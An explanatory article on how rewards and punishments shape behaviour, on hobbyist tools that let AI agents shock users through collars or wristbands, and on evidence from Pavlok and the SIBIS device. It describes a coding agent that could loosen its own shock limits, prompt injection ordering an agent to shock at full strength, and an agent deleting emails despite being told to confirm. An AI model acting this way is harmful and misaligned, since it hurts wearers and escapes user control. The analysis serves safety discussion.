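# AI systems that can reward or punish their users, and the lessons of the dispute over behavioral shock devices

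## How rewards and punishments change behavior, and what a machine needs to deliver them

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems can reward or punish the people who use them. A chatbot can compliment its user, and an app can award points or take them away. If someone has connected the software to suitable hardware, it can also punish the user with an electric shock. For more than a century, psychologists have studied how rewards and punishments change behavior, and for much of that time they have used machines to deliver them.

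The basic process is operant conditioning, in which the consequence of an action changes how often a person or animal repeats it. The American psychologist B. F. Skinner described his standard apparatus in *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior* (1957), an article for American Scientist. A hungry pigeon stands in a box and pecks a plastic disk. The peck closes a circuit, which brings a tray of grain within reach for about four seconds. Delivering food just once, right after a peck, raises the rate of pecking.

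The link between peck and grain is a contingency, a rule that makes a consequence depend on what the animal or person does. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (Cesarano, 2026) expresses the strength of a contingency as the probability of the outcome when the response occurs minus its probability when the response does not occur. If a study app praises a student after 80 percent of the five-minute periods spent working and 10 percent of those spent idle, the difference is 0.7. If it praises the student after every period, working or idle, the difference is zero and the praise gives no reason to work. Animals may still learn something without a contingency. When a timer feeds hungry pigeons at regular intervals regardless of what they do, most end up repeating some movement that happened to come before the grain.

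### Adding and removing, pleasant and unpleasant

The study app could produce every basic kind of consequence if it could praise the student, sound an alarm, cancel a streak (the number of days in a row the student has worked) and give a shock through a wristband.

| | Something pleasant | Something unpleasant |
|---|---|---|
| The app adds it | The student finishes a page and gets praise. Finishing pages becomes more frequent: positive reinforcement. | The student opens a game and gets a shock. Opening games becomes less frequent: positive punishment. |
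| The app removes it | The student opens a game and loses a 30-day streak. Opening games becomes less frequent: negative punishment. | An alarm rings until the student opens the book. Opening the book becomes more frequent: negative reinforcement. |

"Positive" means that something is added, and "negative" means that something is removed. Whether a consequence counts as reinforcement or punishment depends on its effect on behavior, not on anyone's intention. Praise that embarrasses a teenager into finishing fewer pages is punishment in this sense, while a shock that doesn't change how much someone games is not, however much it hurts. The shock may still be an aversive stimulus, meaning one that a person will act to escape or avoid. Skinner warned that a punishing consequence has "a much more complex result" than a reinforcing one, and the research on shock devices bears on when punishment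 works and what side effects it has.

Computer scientists sometimes use these terms differently from behavior analysts. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) uses "negative reinforcement" for the tendency to avoid activities associated with unpleasant stimuli, which behavior analysts would call punishment. But the paper's example is negative reinforcement in the ordinary sense, since it describes a rat that gets a shock if it fails to press a button and so presses more and more.

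A machine can control a great deal of behavior through threat while delivering very little punishment. In a procedure devised by the psychologist Murray Sidman, a rat gets a shock every 20 seconds unless it presses a lever, and each press postpones the shock for another 20 seconds. Skinner and his colleague W. H. Morse ran a version with 8 seconds in place of 20. Their rat pressed about 14,000 times in seven hours, roughly once every two seconds, and received only occasional shocks. So a device's log may show few shocks even though the threat of them governs much of the wearer's day. The threat of losing a streak can work the same way on a student who has never lost one.

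A reward's effect also depends on appetite and timing. Food reinforces a pigeon's behavior only when the pigeon is hungry. Cesarano describes an experiment on motor skills in which people who got their reward after one second kept improving, while people who waited six seconds learned fast at first but plateaued early and finished at a lower level. A signal that has come to stand for the reward, such as a token or a word of praise, can keep the reward effective over a much longer delay. Software can give that signal immediately, every time and at any hour, which no teacher or nurse can do.

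When the consequence stops coming, the behavior usually fades, a process called extinction. Shaping builds behavior that the person does not yet show. For example, a study app first praises a student for opening the book, then only for reading five minutes, then only for reading twenty. A program can do this with simple arithmetic, raising the requirement when the student beats it and lowering it when the student falls short.

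A cue can also signal which rule for reward or punishment applies. Skinner and his collaborator Charles Ferster lit the pigeon's disk in different colors and gave each color its own rule for earning grain. The bird pecked differently under each color, and one experiment produced nine distinct ways of pecking under nine patterns on the disk. In the app, the cue might be an icon that shows when study mode is on. A student may learn to leave games alone only while the icon is lit, so good behavior while a device is in use is weak evidence about behavior without it.

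### Reward schedules and persistence

A reward schedule determines which responses earn a reward, and when. Ratio schedules base rewards on the number of responses. Suppose the app gives an average of one coin per ten problems. On a fixed-ratio schedule, the coins arrive at problems 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. On a variable-ratio schedule, they might arrive at 3, 21, 25, 42 and 50. That is also five coins for fifty problems, but the student can never tell whether the next problem will earn one. The number of responses required can vary widely: in *Food Restriction Level and Reinforcement Schedule Differentially Influence Behavior*, a study of mice, it averaged ten lever presses per delivery of sucrose but ranged from 0 to 44.

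Interval schedules depend on elapsed time. On a fixed ten-minute interval, the student gets a reward for the first problem they solve after ten minutes have passed. On a variable interval, the wait changes unpredictably around an average.

Skinner found that each schedule leaves its own pattern of behavior:

- On a fixed interval, pigeons nearly stop after each reward and speed up as the next one comes due.
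- On a variable interval they peck at a steady rate.
- A fixed ratio produces fast runs with a pause after each reward. Skinner compared it to piecework.
- A variable ratio, which he called "the heart of all gambling devices and systems", keeps activity very high for little reward. Animals on it will work at a net loss.

People respond to such schedules much as pigeons do. Skinner cited an experiment by James Holland in which a person sat in the dark and pressed a button to light up a dial whose pointer moved every three minutes. After a few hours, the person was pressing slowly at the start of each interval and then faster, as the pigeon had pecked. Skinner acknowledged that clocks and counters help people cope with such schedules, but he thought that without them people did little better than pigeons.

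Behavior built on occasional rewards also tends to continue after the rewards stop, which psychologists call the partial reinforcement extinction effect. The coin example shows one reason for it. If every problem has earned a coin, the student can tell that something has changed at the first missing coin. On the fixed ratio, the student knows at the tenth problem in a row without a coin. But if each problem carries an independent one-in-ten chance of a coin, the chance of no coins in the next twenty problems is about 12 percent even when the app is working normally, and the chance of none in the next forty-four is about 1 percent. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* explains that partial reward makes extinction hard to tell apart from the training that came before it.

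*Affective–associative two-process theory* reports a related account based on the number of expected rewards that fail to arrive. Skinner's most extreme bird fits it fairly well. After long training at one reward per 900 pecks, the bird pecked 73,000 times in the first four and a half hours without food, but this amounted to only 81 missed rewards. The ratio was fixed, so infrequent rewards can produce long persistence even when they are predictable. Habit may add to the effect. According to *Avian Emotions*, a review of research on birds, animals rewarded only some of the time can learn to carry on right after a failure when trials are close together. Animals that were always rewarded have had no such practice.

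It is plausible that random rewards keep people coming back to an app, but the evidence for this effect is much stronger in animals than in people. *Avian Emotions* calls the effect ubiquitous across species, but *Reinforcement Contingency Learning in Children with ADHD* notes that researchers have tested it mainly in animals. *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others* relays a finding that frequent gamblers take longer than recreational ones to give up a response that is no longer rewarded, but the researchers behind that finding acknowledge that the evidence on gambling is sparse.

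### The parts of an automatic contingency

Skinner's box had most of the parts a machine needs to run a contingency without a human in the room. The disk sensed the peck, a timer or counter applied the rule, the tray delivered the grain and a pen recorded every response. Some modern medical devices work similarly, such as pumps that measure blood glucose and release insulin to match. *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes these devices as a sensor, a control algorithm and an actuator, the part that delivers the treatment. The guidance covers devices that control a bodily variable, but much of its advice also applies to devices that train behavior.

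The sensor often measures a stand-in for what matters. Doctors cannot always measure the oxygen in a newborn's arterial blood continuously, so a device may have to rely on a reading through the skin, and the FDA wants manufacturers to establish how inaccurate that reading can be. The study app has a cruder version of this problem, because it can detect that a page is open but not that anyone is reading, so it will reinforce keeping pages open.

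The rule turns the sensor's reading into a decision. Evidence for a rule applied at one frequency may not support applying it at another. The FDA gives the example of a trial that used a decision table to adjust a drug infusion once an hour, and a device that applies the same table more often.

A machine can deliver rewards and punishments through a screen, a speaker, a motor or an electrode. The posture trainer in *The two-stage therapeutic effect of posture biofeedback training on back pain* uses an accelerometer to detect slouching, then vibrates twice, waits ten seconds and repeats until the wearer sits up. The same motor may therefore punish slouching when it vibrates and reinforce sitting up when it stops.

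The machine also needs a limit on the dose. The FDA suggests constraints on each delivery, on the total over time and on how fast the amount can change. One of Skinner's experiments shows why even a sound rule needs these limits. A pigeon got grain only for a peck that followed a pause of at least three minutes, and every early peck restarted the clock. Although no component had failed, a bird that was losing weight pecked sooner, restarted the clock more often and earned even less. "Nothing but starvation lies ahead in that direction," Skinner wrote. Similarly, a device that repeats a shock whenever the behavior continues could deliver more and more shocks if the shock itself provoked the behavior.

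A record lets someone reconstruct what went wrong. For a device that trains behavior, recording how often the behavior occurs over time is also the only way to tell whether a consequence worked as reinforcement, punishment or neither.

Finally, someone must be able to stop the machine. The FDA recommends a fallback mode for faults and an unobstructed way for a person to take over. It also warns that people who supervise automation tend to watch it less closely and trust it too much, so a stop button is a weaker safeguard than it seems. If a wearable gives shocks, it matters a lot whether the wearer can reach the button or only the supervisor can.

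### Where the target behavior comes from

The target behavior is the one a contingency is meant to increase or reduce. The person being rewarded or punished may choose it, as when an adult buys a posture trainer to stop slouching, or someone else may, such as a parent, a carer, an employer or the company that runs the app. *BEP-IM* (2026), for instance, proposes a system that rewards drivers for gathering sensor data with their cars, using reinforcement schedules to get the coverage an operator wants. Gerber (2020), in *Learning to stand tall*, a history of electronic devices for treating curvature of the spine, describes how, from the late 1960s, behavioral psychologists moved away from selling expert control over people and toward "helping people to help themselves". A posture alarm could be used for either purpose, so the hardware alone does not show who chose the target behavior.

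A machine-learning system can also arrive at the target behavior itself. Engineers train such a system to raise a score, called the training signal. The company behind the study app might, for example, use minutes of use per week as the signal and let the software choose when to praise students. The software may settle on praising sessions after midnight because students who get that praise use the app more, and some students will then drift into studying at night. The company chose the signal, not late-night study, which emerged because training favored whatever raised the signal. The signal is separate from the reward, which is the praise the student receives.

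In its guidance, the FDA already tells manufacturers to state whether the automated part of a device only pursues a treatment goal or also sets it, for example by choosing the target level of a bodily variable. An app company that had examined its system could likewise state whether the system only uses praise to pursue a goal or also chooses the goal. The company remains responsible for the signal even if it lets the system find the target.

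### Fixed rules and learned rules

If the wristband follows a fixed rule, such as one shock each time a listed game opens, with at most five a day, an inspector can read the rule and work out in advance what the student will get. FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a 2019 discussion paper, calls an algorithm "locked" if it gives the same result each time it gets the same input and does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behavior through a defined learning process, so its output for the same input may change over time. FDA acknowledges in the paper that the traditional approach to regulating medical devices was not designed for such software. Safety tests on the version that went on sale may no longer apply once the algorithm has changed.

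A model that has learned from millions of examples doesn't have to keep learning, though, because engineers can freeze it after training. The FDA counts complex classifiers among its examples of locked algorithms. A frozen model doesn't change during testing, but it may contain no readable rule, in which case testers have to infer one from its outputs. AI agents, which are models that act by calling software tools, can also respond differently to identical situations without having learned anything in between, because the language models inside them usually pick their words partly at random.

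A system that keeps learning, unlike one that doesn't, adjusts the rewards as the student's behavior changes in response to them. Skinner made such adjustments by hand. In the experiment with the three-minute pause, a well-fed bird eventually stopped responding, and a hungry one headed toward starvation. But when he and his colleagues adjusted the required pause to a pigeon's own performance, they kept it responding around the clock for 1,500 hours, about two months. An adaptive program can make such adjustments for each user separately, with no experimenter deciding when the session should end.

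Most of the methods described here are in use somewhere. People have connected AI agents to shock collars. Two medical devices, SIBIS and the stronger GED, delivered shocks to people who injured themselves, and the FDA has tried to ban such devices. Clinics pay patients for drug-free tests, experimenters have let algorithms choose rewards to steer decisions, and companies use people's reactions to tune feeds and chatbots. Some laws already apply specifically to companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing relationship with the user.

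## AI agents connected to shock collars

By 2026, hobbyists had written several small programs that let an AI agent give its user an electric shock. The programs use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to other software. An MCP server gives a model a list of tools and their descriptions, and the model decides when to call one. Agents can use the same standard to search a database or add an event to a calendar.

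Some of the hardware comes from dog training. *PiShock for Python*, a toolkit for controlling PiShock, for example, describes PiShock as "an ecosystem around using dog shock collars on humans". Software can send the collar a shock, a vibration or a beep over the internet. The toolkit involves no AI. One of its functions sends random shocks to keep someone "on their toes".

### rlaif and its limits

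A developer who goes by a9lim wrote *rlaif* (2026), which has the most detailed safety limits of these programs. Its name plays on "reinforcement learning from AI feedback", a method of training one AI model on another model's judgments, but in this program the AI's feedback trains the person.

Version 1.0.3 gave the agent three tools: one to check the device, one to read a log and one to shock the user. The agent could not make the collar beep or vibrate as a warning. a9lim wrote that the project's only purpose was "for your agent to be able to zap you". Shocks are off until the user turns them on, and the agent cannot use the tools to change the settings.

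The user sets limits on the strength, length and rate of the shocks. Under the rate limit, each shock uses one token, and the agent gets a new token after a fixed wait unless it already holds the maximum. By default, it can hold three tokens and gets one every ten minutes. An agent that used every token as soon as it could would give 3 + 6 = 9 shocks in an hour. At two seconds each, that is 18 seconds of shock. At the highest limits the code accepts, the agent could give 10 + 60 = 70 shocks of five seconds each, or nearly six minutes of shock in an hour.

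To go above an intensity of 25 or a burst of three shocks, the user must first switch on a setting that declares understanding and consent. But the user can make shocks longer and more frequent without it:

| | Default | Highest without the consent setting | Highest with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity, on a scale up to 100 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Length of each shock | 2 seconds | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
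| Shocks available at once | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Wait for each further shock | 10 minutes | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Most shocks in an hour | 9 | 63 | 70 |
| Most seconds of shock in an hour | 18 | 315 | 350 |

A user who never changes the consent setting can still allow 90 percent of the maximum shock time, although at half the maximum intensity. The program has no daily limit, and even at the default settings an agent could give 147 shocks in 24 hours.

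An intensity of 25 can also cause different amounts of pain in different people. In *An Ecologically Valid Experimental Model for Repeated Evoked Pain*, Blandhol, Tiseth and Ellingsen (2026) adjusted a shock wristband, not a collar, until each of ten volunteers rated the shock about 4 out of 10. One volunteer needed a setting of 25 percent and another needed 90 percent. A numerical cap on a collar's intensity therefore probably protects some wearers much better than others.

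The program has no built-in stop button, and a9lim warns that "an agent may shock you too much". To stop the shocks, the user has to shut down the server, pause the device on PiShock's website, unplug it, or take off the collar. Restarting the server refills the purse, so a9lim advises users not to restart it just to skip the wait.

The agent may also be able to get around the limits. Some apps that work with rlaif are coding agents, which can edit files and run commands if the user lets them. An agent with that access could loosen the settings and restart the server, even without a tool made for this.

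### What the agent has to decide

The limits restrict how much the agent can shock the user, but not what the shocks are for. In *rlaif* version 2.0, the user can describe the purpose in ordinary language. The documentation's example is an instruction to "shock me if I switch to twitter" during a work session. The model then has to decide what counts as switching to Twitter, whether a work session is under way and how strong the shock should be. An inspector could work out the shocks in advance from a fixed rule, but not from this instruction.

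The program has no sensor of its own, so the agent depends on whatever else it can see. An agent that can read the screen may notice the user opening Twitter, but one that sees only the conversation has to wait until the user mentions it. If the user admits to spending ten minutes on Twitter and immediately gets a shock, the shock comes closer in time to the admission than to the lapse, so the user may learn to stop telling the agent.

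The log records each shock and can include the agent's reason for it, but it doesn't record how often the user opened Twitter. Without that count, nobody can tell from the log whether the shocks worked as punishment.

Version 2.0 also added vibration as a reward, using Intiface, software for controlling vibrating sex toys. The documentation suggests giving the reward when the user finishes a block of focused work. The default limits allow five vibrations in a row and another every 30 seconds, or 125 in an hour, compared with nine shocks. The consent setting does not apply to vibrations "because the device cannot hurt you". However, if the computer loses power or the server stops abruptly, the device may keep running until its battery dies.

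In *rlaif*, a9lim explains that by version 3.0 the program allows only one stimulus at a time and leaves a gap of at least a second after each. The change spreads out a burst of shocks without reducing the hourly maximum. The program still has no built-in stop button.

### Other programs

*OpenShock MCP*, by the developer NanashiTheNameless, has much looser limits. Its default limits, an intensity of 100 and a duration of 65.5 seconds per shock, are the highest values it accepts. If the hardware delivered it, a single shock of that length would last more than three times as long as the nine shocks rlaif allows per hour by default combined. The documentation mentions no rate limit. The developer has archived the project and plans no new releases.

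OpenShock MCP requires confirmation before a shock, but the agent supplies it. When the agent calls the shock tool, it sets the intensity, the duration and a field called "confirm", which must be true. This might stop a badly formed command, but it wouldn't stop an agent that has decided to shock the user. The user can approve or refuse each shock only if the AI app asks before each call. Some apps do, although users can often approve a tool in advance.

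OpenShock MCP also has a stop tool, which needs no confirmation. But the agent has to call it, so a user who types "stop" depends on the agent to read the message and act on it. Willison (2026) reproduces a user's account of a similar failure with OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs on the user's own computer. The user had told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting their emails anyway. They could not stop it from their phone and had to run to the computer.

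Another program, *MCP PiShock Server*, allows shocks of up to 15 seconds at intensities up to 100. Its developer, Kyrnepi, warns that the shock devices are "not designed for human use" and could seriously hurt the wearer, for example by disturbing the heart. Kyrnepi advises users to set limits in PiShock itself. PiShock can then reject a command that exceeds those limits, even if the agent's software allows it. *DG-MCP* instead connects agents to DG-Lab's Coyote electrical stimulators.

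All four programs are hobby projects, and a9lim describes rlaif as a work in progress. But at least one company offers something similar. Zapier's *Pavlok Wearable Device MCP* lets any AI assistant that supports the protocol send a "zap" to a Pavlok, a commercial shock wristband. Zapier, which sells automation software, presents the zap as one of thousands of actions it offers.

The developers of these tools do not say how many people use them, and there appear to be no public reports of injuries from shocks triggered by an AI agent. The lack of reports is only weak evidence of safety, since nobody seems to be collecting them. There appears to be no published test of how current models behave when given a shock tool. A test could measure how often a model refuses, how strong a shock it chooses, and whether it raises the intensity when the user keeps lapsing. Researchers could run one without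 hurting anyone, because rlaif can operate with a simulated device.

### The Pavlok wristband

Pavlok is a precursor of these tools, and most of the available evidence on shocks that people choose for themselves comes from its history. *Introducing iPhone masochism* (Griffith, 2014) traces it to the blogger Maneesh Sethi, who hired a woman to slap him whenever he mindlessly opened Facebook. Sethi calculated that his productivity quadrupled, according to The Heights' *Pavlok Uses Small Electric Shocks And Beeping Noises*. He and a friend then reverse-engineered a dog shock collar and linked it to the Chrome browser.

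Several hundred people were testing the wristband by 2014. At that stage, users set themselves a goal and picked a "referee", who got a text message at 7 p.m. each day asking whether they had met it. Users who missed their goal received a shock and the app charged them money, while those who met it could win money or lottery tickets. The system combined positive punishment, negative punishment and positive reinforcement. Sethi told Griffith that the punishment gets a habit started and the reward keeps it going.

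A human referee is slow, so someone who skips a run at 7 a.m. gets the shock twelve hours later. A referee who is a friend, though, will know if the user skipped the run because of the flu. An AI agent could deliver the shock within seconds, but it might not know about the flu.

Users could also shock themselves or let software do it. In *Shocking Myself Awake With the 'Shock Clock' Alarm*, Griffith (2016) describes a wristband that beeped, vibrated and then gave a shock unless the wearer turned it off in time. Sidman used the same kind of negative reinforcement with rats. Griffith slept through some of the shocks and, on other mornings, took off the wristband half asleep and hit the snooze button. The alarm helped mainly when something else had already half woken the wearer.

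Griffith had more success with snacks. A shock at each craving for chocolate and peanut butter made those foods less appealing, and the effect seemed to last when the wristband was off. Dreading a shock was also worse than the shock itself. But this was one reviewer's experience over a week and a half, with no control condition.

Other reviewers had different problems:

- In Vice's *I Wore an Electric Shock Bracelet for Two Weeks*, the writer had to trigger the shocks for nail-biting by hand, and so got into the habit of biting first and taking the shock afterward.
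- The writer of Vice's *I Tried to Fix My Drinking Problem with an Electric Bracelet* began to look forward to the shocks. A shock that someone enjoys may even reinforce the behavior before it.
- A third writer, in Vice's *I Shocked Myself for Five Days to Break My Coffee Addiction*, took 35 shocks on the first day and found no recommended maximum.

### Evidence on whether Pavlok works

In The Irish Times' *Pavlok*, a company representative describes an experiment with the University of Massachusetts in Boston in which smokers wore the company's shock wristband for ten days. The representative says three-quarters of them quit or cut down dramatically, but the article doesn't give the number of smokers or mention a comparison group. People who volunteer to try a shock wristband may be ready to quit anyway, and ten days is too short to show that they stayed off cigarettes.

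Clinicians have had mixed views. A nurse practitioner quoted by Jolly in the Qatar Tribune had worked with five patients using Pavlok and thought it could help people who were engaged in their own treatment. Another source in the article thought it would work better as a prescribed tool, with more education and oversight. Sethi said at the time that the company had only just begun collecting data on long-term success.

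An independent randomized trial could have provided much better evidence. *Aversive Therapy for Smoking Cessation*, run at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, enrolled 48 smokers who wanted to quit. Everyone was to wear a Pavlok and press its button, but only one group would get a shock from it. This is a good comparison because pressing a button makes smokers notice how much they smoke, and that alone might lead them to cut down. However, participants would know which group they were in, and quitting was a secondary outcome, after satisfaction, dropout and time spent wearing the band. The trial ended in May 2021, according to registry data reproduced by Syfrah (2018), but the record contains no results.

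An early experiment with a different device suggests what such a trial might find. Three smokers carried a cigarette case that shocked them when they opened it. According to an abstract reproduced by Behaviorist Book Club, they smoked less as the shocks got stronger but returned to their old level when the shocks stopped. They also spent less time wearing the apparatus. Three people are too few to show how most smokers would respond, but the result points to a basic difficulty with self-chosen punishment, which is that it can discourage people from using the device as well as from the behavior they want to reduce.

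Blandhol and colleagues have since tested whether people can tolerate the wristband, but not whether it changes habits. Ten healthy volunteers each received seven shocks from a Pavlok 3 Pro at unannounced times during one day. All ten completed the study, and none reported an adverse event. On average, they rated the pain at about 4 out of 10 and the interference with their activities at about 2. They felt only 64 of the 70 scheduled shocks, and the app could not confirm that the band had delivered the rest. The researchers note that no independent check of the device's output is publicly available.

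There is reasonable evidence that most healthy adults can put up with a few mild shocks, but almost none that Pavlok changes habits for long. Research on contingent shock for self-injury shows larger effects, but it involves much more severe behavior and different devices.

### Arguments for and against giving an agent the button

The main argument for allowing these tools is that the wearer is an adult pursuing their own goal. A writer who wants to stay off Twitter chooses the goal, buys the collar and sets the limits. If the shocks are mild and the writer can take off the collar at any time, it is hard to see why anyone else should stop them, since people are free to do more painful things to get fit.

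An agent might also fix a weakness of Pavlok. The reviewer who bit first and took the shock afterward had to enforce their own punishment. An agent watching the screen could deliver the shock promptly and would not skip it out of reluctance. It might also make sensible exceptions that a simple website blocker could not.

But an agent might not make them reliably. The same reviewer had set Pavlok to block Facebook and then remembered that the job required using it. An agent could make a similar mistake with a journalist who opens Twitter to check a source. It might also not know that the user is driving if it can see only a calendar and a chat window. Blandhol and colleagues made their volunteers agree not to drive or operate heavy machinery during the study, because a sudden shock could distract them at a dangerous moment.

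Another risk is that an agent that reads emails and web pages may treat text in them as a command, a weakness known as prompt injection. Someone could hide a line in a web page telling any agent that reads it to use its shock tool at full strength. Gadget Review's *AI Agents Crumble Under Guilt Trips, Northeastern Study Reveals* describes researchers who gave OpenClaw agents access to files, emails and apps, then scolded them for sharing too much. Some agents responded by shutting down apps or copying files obsessively. None of them had a shock tool, but the study suggests that people other than the user may be able to push an agent into harmful actions. A successful attack could cause nine short shocks in the first hour under rlaif's default limits, and could be far worse under OpenShock MCP's defaults.

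The agent's settings may also not reflect the wearer's consent. A user might raise the shock limits one evening and find the shocks unbearable the next day, while the agent is still using those limits. The consent setting is a line in a file, and the program cannot verify that the wearer wrote it, so a controlling partner could fill it in.

Someone who has an agent shock them for opening Twitter is trying to bind their future self, who will sometimes want to get out of it. If the agent always stops when asked, the user can escape the punishment whenever they are tempted. If it sometimes carries on, it has to judge whether "stop" means that the user wants to browse Twitter or that something is wrong. No current evidence shows that models can make this distinction reliably, and shocking someone when something is wrong is much worse than letting them browse Twitter. It therefore seems right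 to give the wearer an immediate stop that does not depend on the agent, even though this will make the tool less effective. Being able to take off the collar serves the same purpose, provided the wearer is really free to do so.

### How US law treats consumer shock wearables

A shock wristband seems to fit the US federal regulation in eCFR's *Aversive conditioning device*, which covers any instrument that gives "an electrical shock or other noxious stimulus to a patient" to change undesirable behavior. These devices are in class II, the middle of three risk classes, except those used to reduce self-injury or aggression, which the regulation treats separately. According to FDA's *Product Classification*, a manufacturer must submit a 510(k), a notice intended to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale.

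Pavlok does not appear in RegDataLab's *HCB — Device, Aversive Conditioning Class II*, which lists clearances from 1976 to 1994, including a 1979 product called the Habitsabater and the medical devices SIBIS and GED. This does not prove that the company is breaking the law, because the regulation refers to a "patient", and someone who buys a wristband to stop biting their nails may not be one.

The company might instead argue that Pavlok is a general wellness product. Under FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), the agency does not intend to enforce medical device requirements against low-risk products that promote a healthy lifestyle. The guidance covers claims about sleep, weight and concentration, but not claims to treat a disease, so an alarm that wakes someone up or a collar that keeps them focused might qualify if judged only by its purpose.

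But the low-risk condition is a serious obstacle. A product fails it if its technology may endanger users without specific regulatory controls. The FDA says a neurostimulation product that claims to improve memory is not low risk, because of the dangers of electrical stimulation. It also tells companies to consider whether it already regulates products of the same type, as it does with aversive conditioning devices. The guidance is not binding and does not mention shock wristbands, but they seem unlikely to qualify for the exemption under these criteria. The FDA appears not to have publicly decided whether Pavlok qualifies.

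Congress has excluded some healthy-lifestyle software from the definition of a medical device, while wellness hardware can benefit only from the FDA's decision not to enforce its rules. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* notes that the wellness policy requires both to be low risk. A program such as rlaif, which an unpaid developer gives away for use with a collar made by someone else, does not clearly belong to either category. The FDA may also view the collar and the software differently depending on what their makers say they are for.

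The Consumer Product Safety Commission may have authority over a wristband as a consumer product, but generally not if the wristband is a medical device, although the commission may then have powers under other laws. The federal attempt to ban shock devices does not cover this market. As ACL's *FDA Proposes New Ban* explains, the 2024 proposal applies only to devices for self-injurious or aggressive behavior, not to those for other purposes such as quitting smoking.

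## SIBIS: an automatic shock device and the evidence on contingent shock

Some people with autism or severe intellectual disabilities hit their heads hard and often enough to risk blindness, brain hemorrhage or death. In the 1980s, engineers built the Self-Injurious Behavior Inhibiting System (SIBIS) to stop these blows with contingent shock, an electric shock to the skin that follows a target behavior. Contingent shock is unrelated to electroconvulsive therapy, which induces a seizure. Using SIBIS also differs from an adult choosing to use a Pavlok, because many people who injure themselves this badly cannot make their own treatment decisions.

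Therapists had given such shocks by hand since the 1960s. According to *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention*, the psychologist Ivar Lovaas used shock for life-threatening self-injury because he could keep it brief and measure its strength precisely. The self-injury stopped quickly, but only in some places and around some people. In *Self-Injurious Behavior Inhibiting System*, a developer's account from 1984, Newman explains that the self-injury returned when the attendant who gave the shocks left the room. Like Skinner's pigeons with their colored disks, the children had learned when self-injury would lead to a shock. Attendants also reacted late, and the delay varied.

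NASA's *Self-injury Inhibitor* traces the automatic version to Mooza Grant, whose daughter banged her head. By 1970, Grant had built a device that detected the blows and triggered a shock through wires. On NASA's advice, she took the idea to the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, where engineers made the device smaller and wireless. SIBIS went on sale by prescription after clinical trials in 1987 and 1988.

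### From blow to shock

Newman describes the sequence in the 1984 design:

1. A blow jolts the headband. If the acceleration reaches 2 g, twice that of gravity, a steel ball inside rolls up a slope and closes a switch.
2. The headband sends a coded signal to a module on the arm.
3. The module compares the code with the one in its memory. Each patient has a different code, so one patient's blow cannot shock another.
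4. If the codes match, the module gives a shock lasting 0.1 or 0.2 seconds and sounds a buzzer.
5. The headband counts the signal and the module counts the shock.

No human makes a decision at any point in this sequence. The rule is fixed: one shock for each blow above the threshold.

The engineers found that longer shocks hurt more, and they built a 0.2-second maximum into the chip so that nobody could program a longer one. But Newman mentions no limit on the number of shocks for people who kept hitting themselves. The module could also buzz without giving a shock, and the designers hoped that wearers would come to dislike the sound, which might have reduced the need for shocks.

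The headband's sensor could detect self-injury only if it jolted the head, so it would miss someone who bit their fingers or pressed on their eyes. It also could not distinguish self-inflicted blows from other jolts. Vigorous exercise, including tennis, stayed under 2 g in the engineers' experiments, but a fall or a shove might not.

The counters were a strength of SIBIS. The device counted every blow it detected, so clinicians could see whether the blows were becoming less frequent, whereas the log in rlaif records shocks but not lapses. A mismatch between the two counters would also show that some signals had not produced a shock. However, the counting stopped when the wearer took the device off.

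### The 1990 study

*Clinical Evaluation of the Self-Injurious Behavior Inhibiting System (SIBIS)* (Linscheid, Iwata and colleagues, 1990) reports the main clinical test. The five people treated all hit their own heads or faces, and nobody had managed to control their severe, longstanding self-injury. Sessions lasted from ten minutes to a whole day, in various settings. Sometimes the device gave the shock automatically and sometimes a therapist triggered it, so the results don't test automation alone.

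The self-injury dropped immediately and almost disappeared. Follow-up on four of the five people suggested that the benefit continued and that the treatment had no harmful side effects, although some of this information was anecdotal.

A study of only five people can still provide evidence that a treatment works if it compares each person with themselves, as this one did. In a reversal design, researchers switch the treatment on and off. Suppose a man hits his head about 40 times per session without the device, twice with it, 40 times when it is removed and twice when it is put back on. That pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence. In a multiple-baseline design, researchers start the treatment at different times in different settings or with different people. If the behavior drops each time just when the treatment starts, the treatment is probably the cause.

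These designs are good at showing that a device suppressed a particular person's self-injury. They are much worse at showing how many other people would respond, because researchers choose whom to treat and journals prefer successes. In a reversal design, the evidence that SIBIS caused the improvement is that self-injury returns when the device is off. That same result shows that, at least at that stage, the improvement depended on wearing the device and did not last without it.

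### Longer follow-up

The most useful guide to later results is the *Report of the ABAI Task Force on Contingent Electric Skin Shock* (Perone, Lerman and colleagues, 2022). ABAI is the Association for Behavior Analysis International, a professional association. The task force's four members were volunteers and, according to ABAI's *Contingent Electric Skin Shock (CESS) Task Force*, attested that they had no financial or professional ties to any organization that uses shock.

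They found 18 papers since 1980 on shock for people with developmental disabilities. Six came from staff at the Judge Rotenberg Center in Massachusetts, which uses a stronger device called the GED. The other twelve covered 31 participants, some of whom appeared in more than one paper. The results over time were mixed:

- Four people in the 1990 study kept using SIBIS. For three of them it went on working for up to five years, but for the fourth the effect faded after 32 months.
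- In another study, a person received shocks of 40 milliamps, more than eleven times the 3.5 milliamps of SIBIS. The treatment failed after six months.
- In a study of 12 people by Duker and Seys, 7 were still doing well up to 47 months after treatment began. The measure was how much physical restraint they needed, not how often they hurt themselves.

So shock can keep working for years in people who continue to receive it, though not in everyone. The evidence on stopping shock is much weaker. Two papers described attempts to wean people off SIBIS by shortening the time they wore it, and neither attempt had fully succeeded after five years. Two others reported that self-injury stayed low for 7 to 14 months after clinicians removed the device. None of the four papers tested a method of withdrawing the device.

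In the Rotenberg Center's own records of 173 clients, staff withdrew shock completely for only 27 percent, partly for 20 percent and not at all for 35 percent. The remaining 18 percent stopped for other reasons. These are clinical records without controls and involve a device other than SIBIS, but the center had every reason to want a higher rate of complete withdrawal. The center's clinical director told the task force that shock is in most cases "prosthetic rather than curative". On this view, most clients would have to stay on the device to keep the benefit.

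### What makes punishment effective

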